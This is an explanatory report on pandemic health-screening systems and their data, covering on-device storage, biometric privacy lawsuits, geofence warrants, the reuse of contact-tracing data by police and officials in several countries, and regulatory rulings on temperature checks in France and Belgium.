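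A signed answer can go out of date. If officials identify the holder as a contact an hour after issuing the code, a gate that doesn't query the server will let them in. Issuers can make codes expire daily, so that the phone has to fetch a new one. Each fetch reveals to the server that the person is using the app, but not which doors they pass through. A daily code would have been recent enough for Shanghai's seven-day testing rule. A city that wanted to stop a contact within the hour, or to trace everyone who had been in a shop, would have had a real reason to query the server.

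### Badly secured devices, and people who have to show them

Data stored on a phone or gate machine are only as safe as the device's software. In 2021 the privacy-testing firm AppCensus found that Android phones were writing exposure notification identifiers, both sent and received, to a system log that some pre-installed apps could read. Google said it was rolling out a fix. There is no evidence that anyone misused the log, but it exposed data that users had heard were safe because they stayed on the phone.

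On-device storage can be less secure on checkpoint machines. In 2024 the security firm Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in face-recognition and QR-code access terminals made by the Chinese company ZKTeco. An attacker could open a door with a specially made QR code, and could copy the biometric data stored in the terminal. A terminal that stays on an outside wall for years, run by a property manager with no security staff, is a poor place to store thousands of face templates unless someone keeps its software updated.

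Storing data on a phone also fails to protect it when the owner has no real choice about showing it. At a Shanghai market, people who would not scan a health code could not go in, so no one needed to hack the code. Visitors to the Tokyo Olympics carried their GPS records on their own phones, but had to agree that organisers could use the records in some cases.

Encryption does not stop a shop or an employer from making a voluntary phone record a condition of entry, but legislators can prohibit this. Australia's COVIDSafe law made it a crime to require someone to download or use the app, or to refuse them entry for not having it.

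Police can also seize a phone. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that officers generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. A court can therefore authorize police to search a phone for stored records of encounters or venue visits. US courts disagree about whether police may force a suspect to unlock the phone.

### Does a company possess a face template on your phone?

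American courts have argued about whether a company has legal duties under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act towards a person whose template its software stores only on the user's phone. The Act requires a company "in possession of" biometric data to publish a schedule for destroying them. A company that collects the data must first give written notice and obtain a written release. People can sue for damages if it doesn't.

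In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), users sued over Touch ID and Face ID, which store mathematical representations of fingerprints and faces on the device. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the users captured their own data, using Apple's device and software as tools. The users could switch the features off and delete the data, and they did not allege that Apple had saved anything on its servers.

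A federal judge had reached the opposite conclusion in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), a case about the software that groups faces in Apple's Photos app. The plaintiffs alleged that only Apple could access the data or turn the feature off. The judge found this sufficient to allege that Apple controlled the data, even though it was stored on the users' phones.

Samsung's Gallery app scans each photograph for faces, makes templates of them and groups pictures of the same person. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, users complained that they could not disable this and that Samsung had "complete and exclusive control". The Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 7 August 2026 because the users did not allege that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates, or that the templates were saved anywhere but on their devices. The decision binds federal courts in the region.

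The deciding question in *G.T.* was whether Samsung controls the data because it controls the software. The plaintiffs had a point, since Samsung decides whether a face template exists and how the phone protects it. The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps artists trace portraits. The maker doesn't possess the artists' drawings. This reasoning fits the risk of leaks and reuse, because a company that can't read a template can't sell it or hand it to the police. It fits consent less well. Users in *Barnett* could at least turn the feature off, but the plaintiffs in *G.T.* said they could not, and the friends and strangers in their photographs had even less say.

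The ruling also makes it hard for users to pursue a claim when they don't know what the software does. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that companies know far more about their systems than customers do, but still required plausible allegations before a case could go further. It found Samsung's privacy policy, which said the company "may collect" biometrics, too vague to support the plaintiffs' claim. It also held that they could not infer that templates went to Samsung's cloud just because users could back up photographs there.

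In a commentary for companies published by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown recommend designs in which the template stays on the user's device and the company can't access it. They still advise notices and consent where feasible, because the outcome depends on how each product works. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit, and the judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read the Act. They also assumed, without deciding, that the Act covers these templates.

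In the ruling, the judges contrasted Samsung with a fast-food chain that made workers scan their fingerprints and an amusement park that took fingerprints at the entrance. The operator of a face gate, such as an employer with a terminal at the factory door, looks much more like the amusement park. It owns the machine, chooses whose faces to enroll and can read the result, so storing the templates on the terminal would probably not help it.

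### Location history after Google's move

Google used to keep its users' location histories on its own servers. More than 500 million people had switched on location history, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Police began using these records to find unknown suspects through geofence warrants, which required Google to identify the phones inside a circle drawn around a crime scene. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

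Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced that each user's Timeline would be saved on the phone, with an optional cloud backup encrypted so that Google could not read it. The default for automatic deletion fell from 18 months to three. In December 2023, Bloomberg's *Google Will Stop Telling Police Which Users Were Near a Crime* reported the consequence for police. Google completed the move in July 2025 and has told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

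When location histories are stored on people's phones, police can still get a warrant for the phone of a suspect they have already identified. They can no longer ask Google who else was nearby, because the histories are not stored in one place.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how police searched location data held by Google. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police got a warrant for data on phones within 150 metres of it. Google first gave them an hour of data, without names, on 19 users. Police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside that area, then obtained the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. Police also examined the movements of 16 users whom they never asked Google to name.

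On 29 June 2026 the Court held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It had ruled in 2018 that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a suspect's phone mast records. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google and that two hours was too short to matter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn on the feature, and people use it as a private journal. In her view, it makes no real difference to users whether their history is on the phone or on a server.

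So the right does not depend on where the data are stored, although in practice a geofence warrant works only if a company has them. The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that the court had set the case for argument by October 2026.

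The justices disagreed about the reasons. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), two justices wrote separate opinions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson found fault with the second and third steps, in which officers narrowed the list, and Justice Neil Gorsuch would treat location data as the user's property. Three justices dissented.

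Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are "general warrants", which the Constitution forbids. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fourth Circuit could likewise find Chatrie's warrant invalid but allow the evidence. A San Francisco trial court excluded geofence evidence in 2022.

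*Chatrie* concerned a robbery, and the Court did not rule on what health officials may demand during an epidemic. Google's change covers only Google's data. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, though Google is the only company known to have answered them.

Even with on-device storage, phone companies hold records of which masts a phone has used. These records can't be moved onto the phone, because a network has to know which mast a phone is using to connect a call. Keeping every app's location history on the phone would therefore not have affected South Korea's phone tracing, which used mast records.

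## Were the data used for anything other than public health?

Yes. Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used health codes to stop bank customers from protesting, and police in Singapore, Germany and Western Australia sought contact tracing data to investigate crimes. Israel's security service reportedly used its tracing technology to send threatening texts to Palestinians in Jerusalem.

All these cases involved health codes, check-ins or phone records. Nobody seems to have documented a comparable case for temperature readings. Moscow's police did use face recognition against a protester, but the city's camera network was older than the pandemic.

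### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped paying out savings. Depositors protested in late May outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June, the health codes of other depositors who were travelling to the city, or planning to, turned red, which barred them from public transport and venues. Thornton reports in *Grid Meets Web* that some depositors who came by train scanned a code at the station exit, saw their health codes turn red and could not leave the station.

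After complaints online and in the press, the city's disciplinary authorities investigated and found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 bank customers, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a venue code. The other 871, about two-thirds, were not in the province.

Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, gave the order. Feng ran the social governance department of Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre and was also a senior Communist Party official for political and legal affairs. Two other officials and a deputy manager of the city's big data company carried it out. Feng lost his posts, and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. The other three received demerits.

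*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, a Sixth Tone article, cites legal experts who said that liability for the invasion of privacy had not been settled. On 8 July, a few weeks after the punishments, the journalist Feng Hao reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022) that some customers' codes had turned red again.

To do this, Feng Xianbin's department needed a list of bank customers and someone with the power to change a health code, but not anyone's location history. It is unclear how the department got the list, but each health code was tied to a national identity number, so a list with those numbers would have been enough.

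Staff routinely changed codes by hand. Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen (2023), in *Red, Yellow, Green*, describe what happened when Tao and her friends received yellow codes in the city of Changsha, apparently by mistake. A helpline worker manually turned one code green. Another code turned green seconds after a neighbourhood worker submitted a complaint. That worker had earlier explained that many departments could issue yellow codes, but the neighbourhood office could neither issue nor cancel them.

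Officials needed some way to correct mistakes, so a ban on manual changes would have hurt people like Tao's friends. If officials had been required to record a medical reason for every change, and an outsider had checked the records, the 1,317 false codes could have been found without depositors having to complain.

Local governments could also change the rules for whole groups. Thornton reports that engineers at Alibaba's cloud company altered the health code of Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, at the request of officials who wanted to track "key populations". Officials could mark the city's 8 million migrants as provisionally safe and could easily withdraw that status.

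### Health-app data and the Chinese police

Thornton also cites a 2020 New York Times analysis of the health code that Hangzhou developed with Alipay. Once a user gave the software access to personal data, it sent the person's location, city and an identifying code number to a police-controlled server. Peterson's report that the app shared data with the Ministry of Public Security is probably based on the same analysis.

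It is harder to say whether this was a use outside public health. Shanghai computed its code colours partly from police records, so police could have a role in epidemic control. There seems to be no public evidence of what the police did with the Hangzhou data. But if a health agency later deletes its records, it can't guarantee that the police have deleted theirs.

### Singapore's assurance and the law that followed

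In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's TraceTogether system, said that officials would use its encounter data only for contact tracing (Mothership, 2021). On 4 January 2021 the government disclosed in Parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

Balakrishnan explained the next day, in a speech published as *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), that section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code let police order anyone to produce data for an investigation. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said.

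TraceTogether kept its encounter records encrypted on the user's own phone or Bluetooth token, so police had to make people hand over their devices one at a time.

Singapore's police had asked for TraceTogether data once, after a murder in May 2020. They got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app, a home affairs minister of state said in a speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Tan, 2021). Yet the Ministry of Digital Development and Information later said the police would keep TraceTogether data from that case indefinitely. In these statements, neither the minister of state nor the ministry explained where that data came from, though it may have been someone else's device.

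Parliament passed a law on 2 February 2021 that overrode the police's general power. Public agencies could use identifiable data from TraceTogether and the SafeEntry venue check-ins only for contact tracing, or for investigating and prosecuting seven categories of serious offence. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists them:

- offences involving explosives, firearms and other dangerous weapons
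- terrorism
- killing, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Tan said that only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, and that the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. Sim reported in the South China Morning Post that the government would have to return to Parliament to widen the list.

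Several members of Parliament wanted to widen the law immediately to cover molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but ranked them below the seven categories. The law still left one gap for cases in which a court tried a serious and a minor offence together, because Tan said it would not be feasible to separate the data for the two.

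The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, later told Parliament that police had not used TraceTogether data in any investigation since the 2020 murder, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*.

### Restaurant check-ins in Germany

Many German restaurants and bars used Luca, an app in which guests entered their contact details and scanned a code on arrival. The app encrypted the record, and the health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could read it. In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors, looking for witnesses, asked the local health office for the guests' details. The office obtained the details of 21 people through the app's operator and gave them to investigators, and police contacted the guests with questions.

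According to 9to5Mac (2022), the authorities apparently got the records by simulating an infection at the restaurant. That would explain why the encryption didn't stop them, since a health office tracing a real outbreak would have made the same request.

Germany's Infection Protection Act allowed contact data to be used only for contact tracing, as Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, pointed out in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). He said that the authorities had either not known the law or ignored it, and that they had since admitted their request for Luca app data was unlawful.

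The chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, then reviewed the files and concluded that the access had been lawful. The state justice minister reported this in *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), but offered to explain the Mainz decision only in a closed session.

The Koblenz office did explain its view of three other cases, in which police had used paper contact lists. Two were attempted killings in Trier, one of them linked to an illegal car race, and the third was a suspected gang theft in Neuwied. The office considered these crimes serious enough to outweigh the guests' privacy. It did not take that view of a case in Mainz, where a man had made sexual insults to a waitress. Police had identified him from the contact slip he filled in, and prosecutors dropped the case because they could not use the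 slip.

Singapore listed in advance the exceptions that allowed the data to be used for purposes other than public health, and it refused to add molestation to the list. The Koblenz prosecutors weighed each case after the police already had the data. Deciding case by case in Germany allowed the data to be used in a theft investigation.

Nobody knows how often this happened elsewhere in Germany. Luca's makers said police often asked them for data and they routinely refused, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Officers in Baden-Württemberg also tried to get contact data, but the detectives' association BDK mentions no successful attempt in its summary of the state regulator's annual report. Berlin told its police that the data were only for infection control but kept no statistics on requests, according to Senat von Berlin's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden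 bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022). An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Luca-App* said police in Bavaria had used paper lists for unrelated investigations as early as summer 2020.

After the duty to collect contact details ended in spring 2022, Kugelmann's office also received a few reports that businesses might be using the lists for advertising. It told those responsible that this was illegal and that they had to delete the data at once, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023).

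### SafeWA in Western Australia

Western Australia made venue check-ins compulsory in late 2020 and offered an app for them, SafeWA. The legal scholars Morris and Bunn recount that the state assured residents it would use the data only for contact tracing. Police nevertheless obtained the data twice by ordering the health department to hand them over. They issued one order to find witnesses to the shooting of Nick Martin, a senior member of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth racetrack in December 2020. The other concerned a stabbing in March 2021.

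Both police requests for the data were lawful. The state government asked the police to stop and they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. The police commissioner, Chris Dawson, made no apology, the Bay Post reported. The opposition leader, Mia Davies, called the episode a "massive breach of public trust", according to the Armidale Express.

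In 2021 the Western Australian government rushed a bill into parliament that limited check-in data to contact tracing. iTnews' *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data* quotes the government as saying this had always been the intention. The government chose to bar police from the data, whereas Singapore listed crimes for which police could access them.

### Israel's text messages

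In May 2021, during clashes at Jerusalem's al-Aqsa mosque, Palestinians in the city received texts accusing them of taking part in the violence and warning that they would be held to account. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that Israel's security service had used the same phone-monitoring technology for the texts as for contact tracing. A lawyer at the Association for Civil Rights in Israel estimated that hundreds of people received the texts.

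The service argued that it had an urgent security need to reach people it credibly suspected. In 2022, Israel's attorney general defended the technology as a legitimate security tool but acknowledged that some messages had gone to the wrong people.

Unlike in the other cases, the tool belonged to the security service before the pandemic. The government had lent the health ministry a counter-terrorism system, which the service then used for security again. The texts are not evidence that the service reused health records, but they showed residents what else the system tracking their contacts could do. That may have mattered because some Israelis were already avoiding the programme by leaving their phones at home.

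### What the cases have in common

Every case in which the data were used for something other than public health involved identifiable records, but neither a central database nor a law that didn't address other uses was common to all of them.

| Case | Where the data were | Whom the data identified | Rule on other uses at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou health codes | Central code system | Code holders, by identity number | Provincial rules restricted changes to codes |
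| Hangzhou health code | Server that police controlled | Users, by a code number | A national notice barred other uses |
| TraceTogether | User's device, with names on a government server | Users and people near them | Criminal law let police demand the data |
| Luca | Encrypted, with the app's operator | Guests, by contact details | Federal law barred other uses |
| SafeWA | State health department | Visitors, by contact details | Existing law let police demand the data |
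| Israeli texts | Security service | Phone owners | Existing security powers |

Officials in Zhengzhou broke existing rules that restricted other uses of the data. In Mainz, officials either overlooked a federal ban on such uses or read it narrowly. The law left a gap only in Singapore and Western Australia, and neither place seems to have had another known case since legislators closed it.

TraceTogether shows that storing data on a phone is not enough to protect privacy either. Its encounter records held encrypted identifiers that the government could link to people because it kept their registration details. Balakrishnan confirmed this in a 2021 reply to Parliament, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, explaining that once the server had deleted a user's registration, nobody could decrypt the traces that user had left on other devices.

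No police use is publicly known for the apps built on Apple and Google's system. The system doesn't track locations, and 9to5Mac argues that this is why police couldn't have abused it as they abused Luca. It was more important that no government held a register linking the system's random codes to names, since TraceTogether recorded no locations either and police still wanted its data. A detective who seized one phone would have found only random codes. With two phones, a detective might in theory have shown that their owners had met, but couldn't have identified anyone else from the codes.

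In Australia, the law did more to prevent other uses of the data. The federal COVIDSafe app also had a central store, but the law restricted the data to contact tracing and running the scheme, with no exception for murder investigations. Western Australia's SafeWA app was not covered by such a law at first, and police used its data twice within months. Australia's intelligence watchdog found in 2020 that agencies had picked up some COVIDSafe data while collecting other data, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. COVIDSafe was also a poor target because so few infected users uploaded anything.

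A lack of known cases is weak evidence that the data were used only for public health when nobody counts such cases. Berlin had no figures, and the Bavarian government told its state parliament that searching police files by hand would take too much time and staff. Hawaii's airports are a more convincing example because they kept data for no more than 30 minutes, so an investigator who came the next day would have found none to request.

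Storing no data would not have prevented what happened in Zhengzhou, because an official who controls which colour a phone shows can block a person without seeing any data about them. A daily signed health pass would have the same weakness, since the issuer could refuse to renew it. Preventing such misuse requires a check on who may change a person's status and a quick way to appeal.

### What happened to the gates

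In 2022 Ma reported fears that China's new entrance devices would stay in use after the pandemic and that local officials might abuse them, although the authorities had promised that health codes were only for pandemic control. There seems to be no published count of how many of Shanghai's digital sentinels stayed in use after China dropped its zero-COVID policy that December. There also seems to be no report on whether the face gates in Ruili and in Beijing's Shijingshan district still operate.

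Once venues stopped asking for health codes, sentinels that could only read the codes had little use, but models that also read identity cards or faces and controlled a door could carry on as ordinary entry systems. Housing compounds had wanted such gates partly to manage entry, and they still needed to do that after the health checks ended.

Shanghai began a campaign against compulsory face scanning in 2024. By December, more than 600 supermarkets, 6,300 hotels, 1,200 pools and fitness centres and 2,900 public toilets had stopped forcing people to scan their faces or misusing the technology in other ways, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai curbs use of facial recognition in public spaces* (2024). The city's internet regulator said that face recognition should in principle be used in public places only when clearly necessary, and that operators should remove devices where possible.

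These 11,000 or so venues show how common compulsory face scanning still was two years after the lockdown, but not that it came from the pandemic. The city's account doesn't mention digital sentinels, most of which read codes and cards, and a hotel may scan faces to check guests' identities. A venue could also stop requiring face scans without removing its camera. But a face gate installed for health checks would have been hard to defend under the campaign's rules, because its original purpose had gone.

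Stanley's 2020 prediction that fever cameras would stay up and turn into security scanners does not seem to have a documented example.

### Is it wrong to use the data to solve a murder?

Balakrishnan argued that it would be unreasonable to bar police from any class of data when lives are at stake, and noted that they could already obtain phone and bank records. Tan gave the example of a terrorist attack, after which police might use contact data to identify the rest of the group before it struck again.

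No recorded case is comparable to Tan's example. Singapore's only request produced nothing useful. In Mainz the investigation was still open four months later, and no public account shows that the 21 guests helped. The Western Australian police were investigating serious crimes, but it is unclear what the check-in data contributed. Investigators who can get phone and bank records may gain little from a list of who was in a restaurant.

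Bank customers, however, were never promised that their records would be used only for banking. People gave their names to SafeWA because the state required it and said what the names were for. A government that wants an exception for murder can write it into law before it collects the data, so that people know what they are agreeing to. Singapore wrote its exception into law eight months after giving its assurance.

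The disclosure had little measured effect on Singaporeans' use of the app. In the following month, 350 people asked for their data to be deleted, while more than 390,000 joined, according to Mothership. By the end of April 2021, about 92% of residents over the age of six were enrolled. According to Teo (2022), in *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme (PQ Reply by Minister Josephine Teo)*, about 5,900 users asked to leave from January 2021 to April 2022. That is about 370 a month, so the 350 requests in the month after the disclosure were no more than usual.

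Balakrishnan took the new enrolments as a sign that people trusted the system and the police. AFP's report in the Manila Bulletin suggests another reason to enrol, since some public places, such as malls, were making TraceTogether compulsory. People who had lost trust could also keep the app but switch off Bluetooth, or delete it without filing a request. Balakrishnan acknowledged that some people turned Bluetooth off. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) reports that some users felt betrayed and stopped using the app, but gives no number.

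Losing even a small share of users can make a contact-tracing app less effective. If England's app had lost 1% of its users, it could have recorded about 2% fewer encounters. If the benefit fell in proportion, there would have been about 5,700 more infections in the app's first three months, based on the lower estimate of how many it prevented. Losing 0.12%, the share of Singapore's users who asked to leave, would have meant about 700 more.

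Judging only by the formal requests, Singapore's police exception probably did little harm to the epidemic response. Any harm those requests don't capture is unknown, and the harm to a voluntary app in a less trusting country could have been much greater.

In Germany, some politicians urged people to delete Luca after the Mainz case, but there seem to be no figures on how many did. The app was already of little benefit to public health. Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, surveyed its health offices and found that each had used Luca for between zero and five tracings from April to October 2021. The state's health minister, Hoch (2022), reported this to a parliamentary committee in *Kritische Evaluierung und weiteres Vorgehen bei der digitalen Kontaktnachverfolgungsstrategie*. The state had spent 1.7 million euros on the app. Hoch argued that it had also spared thousands of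 restaurants the work of keeping paper lists and that the public had accepted it well. The state cancelled the contract soon afterwards.

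## What did regulators and courts decide?

Regulators and courts mostly asked whether an operator had a legal basis for screening people, and seldom whether the screening found infected people. France's highest administrative court stopped the use of thermal cameras in one town's schools because no legal text covered them. Belgium's data protection authority fined two airports for much the same reason. Israel's Supreme Court accepted mass phone tracking for a few weeks, required a statute for it to continue, and later restricted tracking under that statute.

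### When is a temperature check data processing?

The GDPR applies to personal data that an operator processes at least partly by automated means or keeps in a file. An operator whose check falls outside that scope needs no legal basis, privacy notice or impact assessment under the regulation.

On 17 April 2020, Lisses, a town south of Paris, began using a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building and portable ones operated by staff in its schools. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, asked a court in Versailles to stop the use of the cameras and lost. It appealed to the Conseil d'État, whose urgent-applications judge can act against a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a basic freedom. The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 26 juin 2020* (2020) allowed the fixed camera and stopped the use of the portable ones.

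At the town's request, the supplier had delivered the fixed camera without any memory. People who chose to stand in front of it saw a colour that showed whether their temperature was above normal. No employee operated the camera or saw the result, and anyone could enter without standing in front of it. The judge held that the town collected no data this way, so the GDPR did not apply.

In the schools, staff pointed the cameras at pupils, teachers and other workers on arrival and during the day. Parents had to collect a child with a high reading. The order says adults were "invited" to leave, but the court's press release, *Caméras thermiques à Lisses* (Conseil d'État, 2020), says they had to. These cameras recorded nothing either, but the judge still treated their use as processing because someone acting for the town obtained the reading and the town acted on it.

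The judge also found that a device processes data automatically if it compares a temperature with a norm and shows a colour, but not if it only displays the number. The readings were personal data because the staff necessarily knew who the pupils and teachers were, even if the picture showed only the outline of a body.

This distinction can produce odd results. Under the French reasoning, the GDPR does not apply if a guard who knows a visitor reads 38.2°C on a plain thermometer and turns him away without writing anything down. If the thermometer also lights up red at 38°C, the GDPR applies because the processing is partly automated, even though the visitor is turned away in both cases.

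A machine that combines the temperature check with face identification or a health code identifies the person while measuring them, so there is little doubt that the reading is health data about a known individual. Readings from a fever camera that only detects faces in a crowd of strangers are harder to classify.

In *Caméras thermiques et surveillance sanitaire, quel régime ?*, a commentary on the order, Bioy (2020) doubts that the fixed camera was as anonymous as the judge assumed, because ordinary security cameras in the entrance hall could have shown who stepped up to it, how they reacted, or who avoided it. Six weeks earlier, the same court had taken a stricter view of police drones over Paris, treating their unrecorded footage as personal data because someone could have used it to identify people. Bioy finds the approach in the later order more reasonable, but notes that the court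 showed more trust in a town hall than in the Paris police.

Bioy also points out that a device may have no health value if it relies on people's goodwill. The town hall camera could prompt a considerate person to go home, but it could not keep anyone out. An operator who wanted to turn feverish people away had to meet the GDPR's conditions.

### What the schools lacked

The GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The judge considered three that could have covered the town's school cameras. The first was a legal text that set out the public interest and the safeguards. The second was a prevention policy with its own legal text, carried out by health professionals bound by medical secrecy. The third was the explicit consent of everyone measured.

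Lisses had no legal text authorizing the cameras, and municipal employees operated them. The town said it had sent each family a consent form for the national rules on returning to class. It could not show that it had collected and checked the forms, or that families had agreed specifically to the cameras. Consent would have been invalid anyway, because a child could not attend school without accepting the check.

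The town had also made no impact assessment. The judge required one because such cameras had been little used before and their value to public health was disputed, and held that its absence alone made the processing illegal. The judge considered the dispute only as a reason to require an assessment, and did not ask how many infected pupils the cameras might find.

Bioy recounts that on 28 April 2020 France's public health council advised against fever checks at entrances, estimating that they would detect fewer than 20% of contagious people. A decree of 11 May nevertheless allowed the checks for air travel and let airlines refuse to board passengers who would not take part. The decree gave airports a legal basis that schools lacked, although the evidence for the checks was no better in airports.

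### Similar lines in Brussels and Berlin

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, published guidance on temperature checks on 1 September 2020. According to *Body temperature checks by EU institutions* (2020), manual checks that measure only temperature are in principle outside the data protection rules if they are not recorded or followed by other data processing. The thermometer with the red light might therefore fall outside the rules, since a person operates it. The EDPS wanted a human involved in any compulsory check and asked institutions to review regularly whether the checks were still necessary as the science developed.

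Germany's data protection authorities went further ten days later. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, summarises their joint position that automated checks were not permissible in public areas such as shopping centres and airports. The authorities cited the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, to argue that a raised temperature is not necessarily a sign of COVID-19. They also argued that masks, distancing and limits on customer numbers would work better and intrude less.

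This was guidance rather than a ruling, but it addressed whether the checks worked and whether a milder measure would be enough. The authorities were more open to workplace checks, on occupational safety grounds, if health professionals bound by secrecy took the readings. Like Privacy International, they did not accept consent as a basis.

They also recommended accurate cameras that captured only the forehead and inner eye corners, and that recorded or raised an alarm only above a temperature threshold. The example threshold in the blog's summary is 36.8°C, a normal body temperature, so an employer who applied it to corrected readings would flag a large share of healthy staff.

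### Why a ministry's protocol was not enough in Belgium

Brussels Airport began screening passengers on 15 June 2020. *Beslissing ten gronde 48/2022* (2022), the decision in the case by the Belgian data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit), describes the procedure. Passengers walked through a camera lane outside the terminal. The system turned the video into still pictures, framed in green, or in red if the temperature was 38°C or higher. It held the last 15 pictures in working memory so that the operator could call back the right person.

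Anyone who showed red twice went to a medical room run by a contractor, Ambuce Rescue Team. Its staff took the passenger's temperature with an ear thermometer and went through a questionnaire on symptoms and medical history. Passengers could not enter the terminal if staff concluded that they had symptoms of COVID-19. The contractor kept the questionnaires in ring binders and emailed the details of high-risk passengers each day to a colleague, who added them to a password-protected spreadsheet covering the whole period.

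Both companies accepted that this was data processing. The regulator held that even briefly storing 15 pictures counted as processing, because people were recognisable in them.

The companies relied on the exception for substantial public interest, which requires an operator to show that the interest is real, that a law provides for the processing with proper safeguards, and that the processing is necessary. The regulator readily accepted that fighting the pandemic was such an interest, but found that the companies met neither of the other two conditions.

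Their main text was a non-binding protocol on commercial aviation, which the federal transport ministry had adopted after negotiating with the industry. Belgium's Council of State had explained in April 2021 that nobody has to obey a protocol that is not a regulation, and that measures meant to bind people belong in an official decree.

The protocol did not order the airport to do anything either. Its June 2020 version mentioned only that Charleroi airport had decided to take temperatures, at the request of airlines. The July version added that Brussels Airport had announced the same decision. Brussels Airport also ended the checks on its own initiative in January 2021, which would have been hard if the ministry had required them.

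The protocol also lacked necessary detail. It did not specify a clear purpose for the checks, what would happen to passengers who refused, or how long operators could keep the data. The ministry published it only after it took effect. Belgium's constitution requires a formal statute to set the essential features of such processing, but each airport had screened passengers in its own way. Brussels Airport had ordered a system with a one-terabyte hard disk. It said it never used the disk, but the regulator was concerned that nothing in the law would have prevented it from doing so. Leaving such choices to operators made it easier to use the data for other purposes.

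In its impact assessment of the camera check, the airport had warned that "currently there is no legal framework" and rated the risk as critical.

The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to contest €200,000 Data Protection Authority fine* quotes the company's reply that it had applied rules imposed by the transport department, and "now we are being fined by another department". The protocol's wording weakens the claim that the rules were imposed. But the ministry had described the checks in an official document, and a company trying to reopen in June 2020 might reasonably have taken that as approval. The regulator answered that an operator must confirm its legal basis before it starts the checks.

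The contractor defended keeping the questionnaires for five years by citing the law on medical records and the time limit for damages claims. A Polish court rejected a similar "just in case" argument in 2025. In the Belgian case, the regulator objected that the companies had chosen the retention period themselves, when the law should have set it.

### Did the Belgian regulator ask whether the checks worked?

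The regulator said that it could not judge whether the checks were medically necessary or whether the scientific reports cited by the parties were accurate, so it looked at the protocol instead. The protocol stated that the EU's aviation safety agency and its disease control centre did not recommend measuring passengers' temperature, and that current knowledge of the virus did not support doing so. The regulator concluded that the companies had not shown the checks were necessary, since the protocol, their own legal text, cast doubt on this.

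The regulator reached this conclusion on narrow grounds. The sentence in the protocol was about measuring temperature so that passengers could travel with an "immunity passport", which is not quite what the airport was doing. If the ministry had left that sentence out, the regulator would have had less to rely on, even though the cameras would have been no better at finding infected people. Unlike the researchers in Okinawa, the regulator had no count of infected passengers found or missed.

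In April 2022, the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined Brussels Airport €200,000 and Ambuce Rescue Team €20,000. It also fined Charleroi airport €100,000 for temperature checks that ran from June 2020 to March 2021. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Temperature checks at Brussels South Charleroi Airport (Belgium)* (2022), Charleroi had relied on the same ministry protocol, and its impact assessment was poor. For about two months, the airport also used its thermal cameras to decide which passengers arriving from high-risk areas should receive information about the virus.

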